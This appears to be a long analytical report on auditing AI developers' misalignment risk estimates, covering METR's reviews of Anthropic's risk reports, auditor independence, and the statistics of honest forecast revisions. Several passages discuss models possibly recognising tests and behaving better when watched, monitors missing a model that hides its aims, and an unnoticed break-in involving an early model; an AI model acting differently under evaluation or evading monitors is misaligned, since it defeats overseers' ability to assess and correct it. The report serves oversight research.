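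### Accepting the figure and rejecting the argument

These verdicts are consistent because a catastrophe happens only if the model is misaligned, it is capable of causing the catastrophe, and the safeguards fail. If an auditor is confident that one of these is very unlikely, the risk can be low even when the evidence on the other two is poor.

A developer also has to justify its confidence in each part of its risk estimate. Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe hidden misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment (a set of checks for misaligned behaviour). It considers such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" overall.

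That step is sound if the four reasons are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts at even odds between the model being aligned and severely misaligned, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned. Four independent pieces multiply the odds of alignment by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which leaves about a 1% chance of severe misalignment. If the pieces overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds are 9 to 1 and the chance of severe misalignment is 10%.

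Different lines of evidence for a risk estimate could realistically share a flaw. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, the main disagreement was about the alignment assessment. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought the model might have recognised some tests as tests. If earlier models also behaved better when they recognised a test, experience with them would also be misleading.

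The next table continues the invented example. The developer treats the four pieces of evidence as independent and trusts its safeguards. The auditor does neither, but accepts the developer's figure for capability.

| | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is severely misaligned | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe, if misaligned | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 60% |
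| **Risk of catastrophe (the three multiplied)** | **0.01%** | **0.3%** |
| Risk if the second figure rises to 50% | 0.1% | 3% |

If "low" means below 1%, the developer and the auditor would both call the present risk low, although the auditor's estimate is 30 times higher. They would disagree about a more capable model, because the developer could repeat its argument and still conclude that the risk is low, while the auditor could not.

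The auditor may also have doubts about capability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed hidden abilities, in which case the second figure should already be 50% rather than 5%. Its average is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and the auditor's estimate of the risk nearly doubles, to about 0.6%.

In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about Claude Opus 4's behaviour and about monitoring. It still accepted that the sabotage risk was low, because of experience with previous models and the model's limited abilities.

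An audit that accepts a risk estimate mainly because models have limited capabilities should be relied on only for a short time, because models are improving, and faster than before. METR later found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

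### How Anthropic's stated risk changed

| Report | Main models | Stated risk from misalignment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | First statement |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | The models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | The models, the evidence and the wording |

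Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for possible later obligations. The report used a single label for its risk estimate, although the strength of the evidence varied by type of harm. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while evading detection, but less against harm from one-off actions.

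In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", this time for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with the rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

The August report raised the rating one step. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the increase was partly a matter of judgement.

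The name of the risk category also changed, from "Sabotage" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August report. The new name sounds broader, since a misaligned model can do harm without sabotaging anything. If the category did become broader, some of the increase may reflect harms that the earlier rating left out. Because all three things changed at once, the step from "very low" to "low" cannot show how much more dangerous the models became.

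Some evidence that emerged in August concerned an older model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic's first search missed involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about the break-in when it rated the risk as very low in February.

METR's remark in March about weeks of public use was still accurate, because the incident happened in testing. But METR had treated the absence of major incidents as reassuring, when an early version of the same model had already been involved in one that nobody had noticed. Preparing for an outside audit led to the discovery of the incident.

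### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The kinds of evidence an auditor can use appear below from weakest to strongest, judged by what each can rule out on its own.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | A misunderstanding about what the company claims | Mistakes, omissions and dishonesty |
| Staff interviews | A false official account, if staff know the truth and speak freely | Whatever staff have misjudged or not noticed |
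| Internal documents | Contrary findings that the company wrote down but did not publish | Problems that nobody wrote down |
| Logs | Past harms of a kind that the search can recognise | Harms that left no record, and abilities the model has not used |
| Independent tests | Abilities or behaviour that would appear often in the tested situations | Rare behaviour, and models that act differently when tested |

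A developer's statement is more useful when the auditor chooses the questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI could still have been wrong, but it could leave out an awkward subject on the checklist only by refusing to answer.

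Interviews can uncover things missing from reports, but staff are not always good judges of what they describe. In METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, users of the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. The benchmark data showed progress less than twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a company can produce far more code without its models improving at the same rate. An auditor with only the interviews might easily have mistaken the productivity estimate for the rate of progress.

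METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had criticised an earlier use of survey evidence. METR did not think the February report adequately supported Anthropic's rating of "very low" for the risk from AI models automating research and development, and METR's concerns included weaknesses in the survey.

Internal documents let an auditor compare what a company knows with what it publishes, which is how Jurkovic and colleagues learned about the weaker monitoring. These documents cannot reveal a problem the company has missed, such as one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats went unfiltered for eleven months, until April 2026. An auditor who read during those months that Anthropic had deployed such filters would have had no reason to doubt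 it. Logs showing which chats had passed through the filters could have exposed the gap.

Large collections of logs are difficult to search. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. An auditor who relies on the result must trust that the first scan didn't miss signs of access and that Claude reported misbehaviour by other versions of itself.

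An auditor of a risk estimate needs both independent tests and logs. Independent tests depend least on the developer's account, so they come last in the table. Logs are better for harms that have already occurred, because a test can only show what a model does now.

METR has had better evidence in some reviews than in others. For the 2025 pilot, it had the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, written answers and staff interviews. For the Opus 4.6 review, it had the passages redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. It based its October 2026 review on a single document, so it had less evidence than a year earlier, although the models were more capable.

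Auditors with more access can reach firmer conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and access to internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) later said that this access let it bound the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. METR also considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than reviews of one model at its release.

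In November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published another mixed assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low. But a company that wrongly believes its models have not crossed the threshold may prepare too late.

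### Audits that a company cannot refuse

METR saw all of this because the companies agreed to show it. The EU's AI Office does not need their agreement. It can request information, which it first did in August 2026, and run its own evaluations, so in principle it can obtain every kind of evidence in the table. But it has about 40 people working on AI safety, too few to spend 11 weeks on each model it supervises.

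The annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will check only compliance with the law. A company could pass by following its safety framework and publishing the required assessments, even if the auditor thought the risk estimates in them were badly supported.

The Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents, which is roughly what METR had for its October review. Those documents were enough for METR to find serious weaknesses in the argument, but not to produce a much better estimate. If legislators want auditors to check the risk itself, they will also have to give auditors access to logs and the right to test models.

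### How independent the auditors are

Anthropic's veto over the October review was the clearest limit on METR's independence. The company has since changed the terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access to its internal systems similar to that of its own risk team, and that it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The October review began before this arrangement, and its reviewers did not have that access.

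Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

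Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not take payment from AI companies but does receive access to their models and free use of them. During the November study, Anthropic offered a job to one of the co-authors, who declined it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw from the project.

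Gyges is right about authority, because a company that can end an auditor's access has power over the auditor even if it never uses that power. METR has twice published the view that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusions, and Anthropic left the phrase "far from adequate" in the October review when it could have removed it. That record fits less well with the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, although outsiders cannot see what an auditor decided not to write.

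Redactions prevent readers from checking the auditor's work. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November study of the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their own research. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it implies.

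### When the method would miss a higher risk

Even a fully independent auditor may use methods that would give the same answer whether the risk was low or high. METR's doubt on this point limits how much anyone should learn from the verdict.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the risk is low, the audit will say so 95% of the time. If the risk is high, the audit will still report a low risk 70% of the time, because the tests and monitors miss most of the problems. After a verdict of "low", the chance that the risk is high is

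(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 16%

The audit has barely changed the regulator's view. If it missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would lower the chance of a high risk to about 3%.

An auditor can measure how often a developer's monitors miss some kinds of misbehaviour by planting known examples in the logs and counting how many the monitors catch. This works for behaviour that people already know how to imitate. Nobody has a confirmed example of misbehaviour by a model that hides its aims well, so the miss rate for the most serious failures remains a guess.

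## When upward revisions show that the initial estimate was too low

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its stated risk from "very low" to "low". Evidence about GPT-4.5's data centre later implied that the model used about twice the compute Epoch had listed, or more. Whether a publisher should have given the higher figure from the start depends on what kind of figure it was and what the publisher knew at the time.

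### Why the average revision should be zero

In the first worked example, an analyst's estimate of an undisclosed training run had a mean of 12.2, in units of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the company is about to tell officials whether the run crossed the legal threshold of 10. If it did not, which has a 60% chance, only the values 4, 6 and 8 remain possible, and their mean is 6.33. If it did, the values 12, 20 and 60 remain, with a mean of 21. The average of the two possible new estimates is

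0.6 × 6.33 + 0.4 × 21 = 12.2

This equals the current estimate, and it would do so for any evidence the analyst might receive. Because a mean is a weighted sum, grouping the values by what the evidence might show, and then averaging the means of the groups, adds up the same terms in a different order. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation:

mean now = P(evidence appears) × mean if it appears + P(it does not appear) × mean if it does not

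The right-hand side is the average of the publisher's possible next estimates, so if the publisher's figure is an honest expected value, the publisher must expect an average revision of zero. Someone who expects to raise a figure, on average, should raise it now. If the analyst expected the next estimate to average 15, today's mean would already be 15, and 12.2 would leave out something the analyst believed.

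Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an informal version of the rule for probabilities. A high chance of seeing weak evidence for a claim has to balance a low chance of seeing strong evidence against it.

Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that an honest estimate can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other, although people sometimes assume it can't. The analyst's estimate has a 60% chance of falling by 5.9 and a 40% chance of rising by 8.8. The two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

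The rule concerns only what the publisher expects. An outsider with better information may be able to predict that an honest but badly informed estimate will rise.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has proposed an exception. He argues that people can rationally expect their beliefs to shift in a particular direction when they cannot tell what a piece of evidence should make them think. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this. Even if Dorst is right, readers would want to know that a publisher expects to raise a figure.

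### How far an honest figure can rise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised this estimate to more than 10%. He wrote in a later essay that he had realised fairly soon after publication that 5% was too low.

Carlsmith's reasoning also used the same work's 65% estimate that developers would build the relevant kind of AI system by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a 7.7% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. He would then have to be about 92% confident of humanity's safety once they existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that, so the 5% estimate was inconsistent with what he already expected to think later.

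Part of the rise could still have happened without a mistake in the initial estimate. Carlsmith gives the example of someone in a boat who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If the river is safe, they will pass a sign a mile before the point where the waterfall would be. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, but this small rise is balanced by a 20% chance of dropping to zero. In the same way, learning for certain that the dangerous AI systems would exist could have taken Carlsmith from 5% to 7.7%. Going above 10% required a surprise or the correction of a mistake.

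If an estimate cannot be negative, an honest publisher should think there is at most a 1 in *x* chance that it will ever rise *x*-fold. Suppose a publisher with an estimate of 5% thought there was a 60% chance of raising it to 10%. The next estimate would then average at least 0.6 × 10% = 6%, so 5% is too low to be the mean.

A theorem called Ville's inequality extends the limit from a single revision to a whole series. Van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, explain it through gambling, where the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%. An honest mean behaves like the gambler's money, whether it estimates a probability, an amount of compute or damage in euros.

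Some honest estimates reach this limit. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the theorem can hold with equality when the changes are continuous. If a forecast of 5% moves in very small steps until the answer is known, it will reach 10% about half the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases it will later fall to zero. A doubling is therefore weak evidence that the first figure was too low. A tenfold rise is stronger evidence, since an honest estimate has at most a 10% chance of rising that much. Carlsmith's figure only doubled, and the case that it began too low rests on his own explanation.

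No such limit applies to downward revisions. An honest estimate of 10% can have a 90% chance of halving to 5% if it has a 10% chance of rising to 55%.

### Four reasons a published figure rises

| Why the figure rose | Example | Did the earlier figure mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity itself grew | A developer trains a released model further, which adds to its compute | No, if the figure had a date |
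| The evidence was a real surprise | A leak reveals far more chips than anyone thought likely | No |
| The figure was a lower bound, a confirmed count or the most likely value | Epoch's count of at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold | Only if readers could take it for an expected value |
| The publisher knowingly started low | An agency believes a risk is 20% and publishes 5% | Yes |

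Growth can explain why a measurement of the present rises over time, but not why a forecast for a fixed date rises predictably. Suppose an agency reports that 20 models exceed a threshold in January and 40 in June. Both counts can be correct. Now suppose that in January it forecasts 50 models by December, and in June it raises the forecast to 60. The January forecast should already have included the growth the agency expected, so growth explains the revision only if it was faster than expected.

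A publisher can easily call evidence surprising after seeing it. The claim is more convincing if the publisher gave that evidence a low probability beforehand. When a company says that a model's performance forced it to raise a risk estimate, an auditor should look for the company's earlier forecast of that performance.

A lower bound or a confirmed count can only rise, unless somebody finds a mistake in it, so an increase doesn't mean the publisher was wrong. Epoch's count of 201 left out 126 doubtful models. If each had an even chance of qualifying, a figure invented for this example, the expected count would have been 201 + 63 = 264. If Epoch had presented 201 as its estimate, it would have been too low from the start. Readers who aren't told that such a figure is a minimum will probably plan for too few models.

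The agency that believes the risk is 20% may plan to raise its published estimate from 5% to 20% in steps, to avoid causing alarm. Each step will look like a response to new evidence, although the agency has learned nothing. Publishing "at least 5%" instead would be true but would still conceal the agency's real estimate.

Legislators may still start low with a compute threshold, because a threshold is a decision rather than an estimate.

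### Most likely value, median and mean

If a published estimate is the most likely value, later revisions will predictably tend to raise it when the true value is more likely to be far above the estimate than far below it. This is typical of quantities calculated by multiplying several uncertain factors, such as training compute or the annual harm in a risk model. The logarithm of such a quantity often roughly follows a bell curve, and the quantity is then called lognormal.

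Suppose the median is 100 and the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval then runs from about 19 to 520, a factor of 5.2 either side of the median, which is more precise than the compute estimates that Epoch labels "likely". The formulas for the other two figures are

most likely value = median × e^(−*s*²) = 100 × 0.37 = 37

mean = median × e^(*s*²/2) = 100 × 1.65 = 165

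where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The most likely value is low because the probability is packed closely together among small values and spread thinly over large ones. The few very large values pull the mean up, as in the training-run example.

The true value has an 84% chance of exceeding 37, a 50% chance of exceeding 100 and a 31% chance of exceeding 165. These three figures change differently as evidence arrives. The next table shows how they change on average if research first halves the standard deviation to 0.5 and later reveals the true value.

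| Published figure | At first | Average after the research | Average once the truth is known | Chance that the first revision is a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 37 | 113 | 165 | 81% |
| Median | 100 | 145 | 165 | 50% |
| Mean | 165 | 165 | 165 | 33% |

Even a publisher with unbiased beliefs will, on average, triple its estimate at the first revision if it always gives the most likely value. If it gives the mean, it will lower the estimate two times out of three, but the occasional rises are large enough to keep the average revised estimate at 165. If it gives the median, rises and falls are equally likely, but the rises are larger.

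Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter far more. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases the ratio of the mean to the most likely value from 4.5 to about 400.

Before judging a publisher's revisions, an auditor needs to know whether the published figure is a mean, a median or a most likely value. If it is the median of a lognormal quantity, the auditor can compare logarithms, because the logarithm of the median is the mean of the logarithm, and its revisions should average zero. If it is the most likely value, the auditor should expect a history of increases, and the remedy is to publish the mean or the range as well.

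### Testing a record of revisions

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that needs only the forecasts themselves. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that if each forecast already contains everything known at the time, a revision should be uncorrelated with the revisions before it. Researchers usually fit the equation

revision = *α* + *β* × previous revision + random error

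If the forecasts are honest expected values, both *α* and *β* should be close to zero. When *β* is zero, a positive *α* means that the publisher raises its figures on average, as it would if it started too low. A positive *β* means that each revision tends to be in the same direction as the one before. In Nordhaus's tests of economic, energy and oil-price forecasts, 50 out of 51 showed this positive correlation.

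A publisher that reacts slowly to news may revise upward several times even if its first estimate was fair. Suppose strong evidence justifies going from 10% to 30% at once, but the publisher goes to 15%, then 22%, then 30%. The 15% and 22% estimates were too low, but the original 10% was not. Over many forecasts, slow reactions to good and bad news cancel out, so the average revision is near zero, whereas a publisher that habitually starts too low will revise upward on average.

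People often react slowly to new information. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 changes to forecasts and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* (Fuhrer, 2019) found the same under-reaction among individual respondents to surveys of households and professionals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets under-react mainly to strong evidence and over-react to weak evidence. Official forecasters also react slowly. *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts* (Chang and Levinson, 2020) found that errors in the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth correlate with the staff's own revisions.

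The test works only if every forecast in a series concerns the same thing. Franses (2019), in *Professional Forecasters and January*, applied it to monthly forecasts of the next year's economic growth in 13 countries and regions. Each January the forecasters move on to a new target year, so the change from December is not a revision. With the January changes included, *β* was close to zero everywhere except Norway. Without them it was positive in all 13 cases, from 0.08 to 0.21, and statistically significant in 12. The *α* values were negative, at about −0.03 percentage points a month, so the forecasters tended to start the year too high and then come down. (Recessions hit many of these economies together, so the 13 results are not independent.)

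The same mistake is easy to make with AI risk. A company that rates each year's newest models rates different models each time, so its ratings are not a series of revisions in Nordhaus's sense.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, which matters if modellers use them as stand-in experts. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's current belief predicts its next revision, as it would if the model tended to become surer of whatever it already believes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents and corrects for random noise in their stated beliefs. If one estimate is too high by chance, the change before it looks too large and the change after it looks like a reversal. Without the correction, this noise can make an agent that revises its beliefs too slowly appear to over-react.

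### Measuring total movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test something else: whether a forecaster's probabilities move around too much or too little for what the forecaster ends up learning. They square each change in the probability and add up the squares. If the forecast starts at *p* and continues until the answer is known, the total should average

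*p* × (1 − *p*)

The proof uses the rule that revisions average zero. If a probability *p* changes by *d*, its square becomes *p*² + 2*pd* + *d*². Since *d* averages zero, so does the middle term, and the expected square grows by the average of *d*². The expected movement is the sum of these averages over all revisions, so it equals the average final value of *p*² minus its starting value. The final probability is either 0 or 1, so squaring leaves it unchanged, and its average is the starting probability *p*. The expected movement is therefore *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

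Take a forecast that goes 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 100%. Its movement is

0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.60² = 0.41

A well-calibrated forecast that starts at 5% has an expected movement of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. This forecast moved nearly nine times that much.

This is weak evidence against the initial forecast. An honest 5% forecast could produce a total of 0.41 or more up to 12% of the time, because if it happened more often, the average would exceed 0.05. By this bound, the total would have to reach 0.95 to reject an honest 5% forecast with 95% confidence. A forecast that jumped straight from 5% to 100% would have moved 0.90, more than twice as much as the gradual one. Most of the excess movement comes from the event having happened, which an honest 5% forecaster expects one time in 20. Very little comes from the steady climb.

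The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Suppose an agency publishes 5% for many events that it thinks have a 20% chance, and each forecast then moves directly to 0% or 100% when the outcome is known. If the agency's private view is right, the average movement will be 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.18, almost four times the amount expected if 5% were correct. Slow updating usually produces too little movement, so the test can help distinguish it from an initial estimate that was too low.

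In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. Prices in a large sports betting market moved almost exactly as much as they should have, after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like noise.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 63 honest forecasts that start at 5%, or about 1,000 that start at 0.3%, the median expert's estimate of annual risk in the biosecurity survey described earlier. Nobody has a record of either size for catastrophic AI risk.

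The test also can't detect predictable revisions that start at 50%, because the expected excess there is zero whatever the forecaster does next. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass. For a quantity such as compute, the squared changes should match the fall in the publisher's variance (the square of the standard deviation), so an outsider can test the record only if the publisher reports the uncertainty of each estimate.

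### When a steady trend is honest

Suppose an agency raises a risk estimate six times in a row. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the probability of this would be (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. But an unbiased estimate might have an 80% chance of rising by one point and a 20% chance of falling by four at each revision, for an average change of zero. Six rises in a row would then have a 26% chance. Even at 1 in 64, a regulator who follows 64 estimates should expect to see one such run on average.

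Augenblick and Rabin describe a candidate who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If the chance of a gaffe is 50% in each of the last three weeks, the correct forecast of a win starts at 12.5% and doubles after each week without one, to 25%, 50% and 100%. This is almost the same pattern as the series that looked suspicious above, and it has a 1 in 8 chance of happening. With many small risks instead of three large ones, a forecast can climb smoothly from 50% to 100% half the time.

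A well-calibrated estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe usually falls slowly and occasionally jumps. Suppose an agency puts the annual risk at 1%, using the Beta prior from the earlier section with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99. After a year without a catastrophe, its estimate falls to 1 ÷ 101, or 0.99%. After a year with one, it rises to 2 ÷ 101, or 1.98%. The fall is about a hundredth the size of the rise but about 100 times as likely, so the average revision is zero. Under this prior, the chance of six falls in a row is 94%, so such a run does not show that the agency's initial estimate was too high.

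Quiet years by themselves should lower an estimate, so one that rises through several of them needs another explanation. The agency should be able to say whether the rise reflects evidence from near misses or capability tests, or whether newer models have made the risk itself larger.

Hindsight makes honest estimates look worse than they were. In the training-run example, the true figure had a 20% chance of being 20 or 60, and the initial estimate of 12.2 was too low in both cases. Someone who looks only at models that proved unexpectedly large will find that almost all of the early estimates rose. A fair test includes every forecast the publisher made.

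*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* questions the advice that people whose estimates keep rising should move straight to where the trend is heading. The advice is right for a publisher who expects to raise its estimate again. But a past trend does not show where the figure will end up, and an honest forecaster who has raised an estimate six times should still expect the seventh revision to be zero on average.

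Repeated errors in the same direction across many separate forecasts are much stronger evidence. In *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman cites the US Department of Transportation's repeatedly biased forecasts. The original error troubles him less than the fact that the department made the same kind of forecast after the data had refuted it.

An auditor with only one estimate can check it as Carlsmith checked his own, by asking what the publisher would estimate after a particular result and how likely that result is. In the biosecurity survey, the median expert's estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. One person could consistently give both figures only if they thought the chance of such a match by 2028 was 20% or less, which fits with most participants expecting it later. If a company gave the same two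 figures but thought the match had a 40% chance, its overall estimate should be at least 0.4 × 1.5% = 0.6%, so the auditor could tell it to double its published figure before any new evidence arrived.

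## How low initial estimates affect readers and how to publish figures that may change

People act on an estimate before anyone revises it, so a first figure that is too low can do harm even if its publisher was honest. The harm depends partly on how readers treat first figures and revisions, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

### The pull of the first number

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune. Participants watched the wheel stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number therefore moved the median answer by 20 points, or 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce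 the effect, which psychologists call anchoring.

The anchoring effect has replicated well. In 2014, researchers in the Many Labs project asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, and found larger effects than the original study had.

A published estimate contains information, unlike a number on a wheel, so it is reasonable for readers to move towards it. But their own estimates are then no longer independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst working alone would estimate that 60 models exceed a threshold, but first sees an official figure of 20. If the analyst moves 36% of the way towards that figure, the resulting estimate will be about 46. Five analysts who had seen the official figure would all be too low for the same reason, so averaging their answers would not help. They can avoid this by writing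 down their own estimates first, as experts do under the IDEA protocol.

### What readers expect after a revision

Readers who see a forecast rise tend to expect it to rise again. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) calls this the trend effect. In Hohle and Teigen's first experiments on it, in 2015, 62 Norwegian students read that a fictional climate scientist now thought the most likely sea-level rise by 2100 was 40 cm. Students told that the scientist's previous figure was 20 cm predicted that the next would be 50 cm on average, while those told it was 60 cm predicted 37 cm. Only 16% of the students expected the latest estimates to stay the same.

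If the forecast is an honest expected value, the latest figure is the best guess of the next one. The students might have suspected that a human forecaster was reacting too slowly, as Nordhaus found forecasters often do. To check this, the researchers recruited another group of 243 Americans and told half of them that a computer model had produced the forecasts. Of these, 68% still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a scientist. The effect also persisted in the 2019 study when people thought about the forecast more deliberately.

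In another experiment, some people read that the earthquake risk in their city had risen from 20% to 35%, and others that it had fallen from 60% to 45%. Most people in each group expected the change to continue, so both groups predicted a risk of about 40% on average. The two groups were also about equally worried, although the second group's current risk was ten points higher.

These participants usually saw only two figures and little explanation for the change, so the effect may be weaker when a publisher gives reasons. Still, an agency that raises a risk estimate in small steps to avoid alarm may cause more alarm, because readers may expect the estimate to keep rising past the figure the agency has in mind.

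### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than a numerical range. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that stating uncertainty numerically is fine, and adds that people should be less confident in an uncertain number.

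Announcements that leave out uncertainty can lose more trust when later information conflicts with them. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a confident or an uncertain announcement about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust and became less willing to be vaccinated.

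Stedtnitz and colleagues found a similar benefit in an experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a confidence interval for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make people less willing to take it. When the results later turned out worse than expected, but still within the interval, people who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine. Charlotte Dries, interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), also found that stating uncertainty limits the loss of trust when evidence changes.

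These experiments measured reactions to a few short messages, mostly about vaccines. They did not test what happens when an agency revises a figure five times in three months. The protection that Stedtnitz and colleagues found also depends on the result falling inside the published interval.

### Physicists and the charge of the electron

Experts often give intervals that are too narrow, even in precise sciences. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of constants such as the charge of the electron, and found that physicists' reported uncertainties consistently understated their actual errors.

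In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman used measurements of the electron's charge to show how scientists can fool themselves. Robert Millikan had measured the charge with falling oil drops and got a slightly low answer because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose only gradually because physicists looked harder for mistakes when a result was far above Millikan's.

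The table compares the modern value of 4.8032 with Millikan's values and those Raymond Birge recommended in his reviews of the constants (all in units of 10^−10 electrostatic units).

| Estimate | Value | Stated uncertainty | Error ÷ stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, 1913 | 4.774 | 0.009 | 3.2 |
| Millikan, 1917 | 4.774 | 0.005 | 5.8 |
| Birge, 1929 | 4.770 | 0.005 | 6.6 |
| Birge, 1941 | 4.8025 | 0.0010 | 0.7 |

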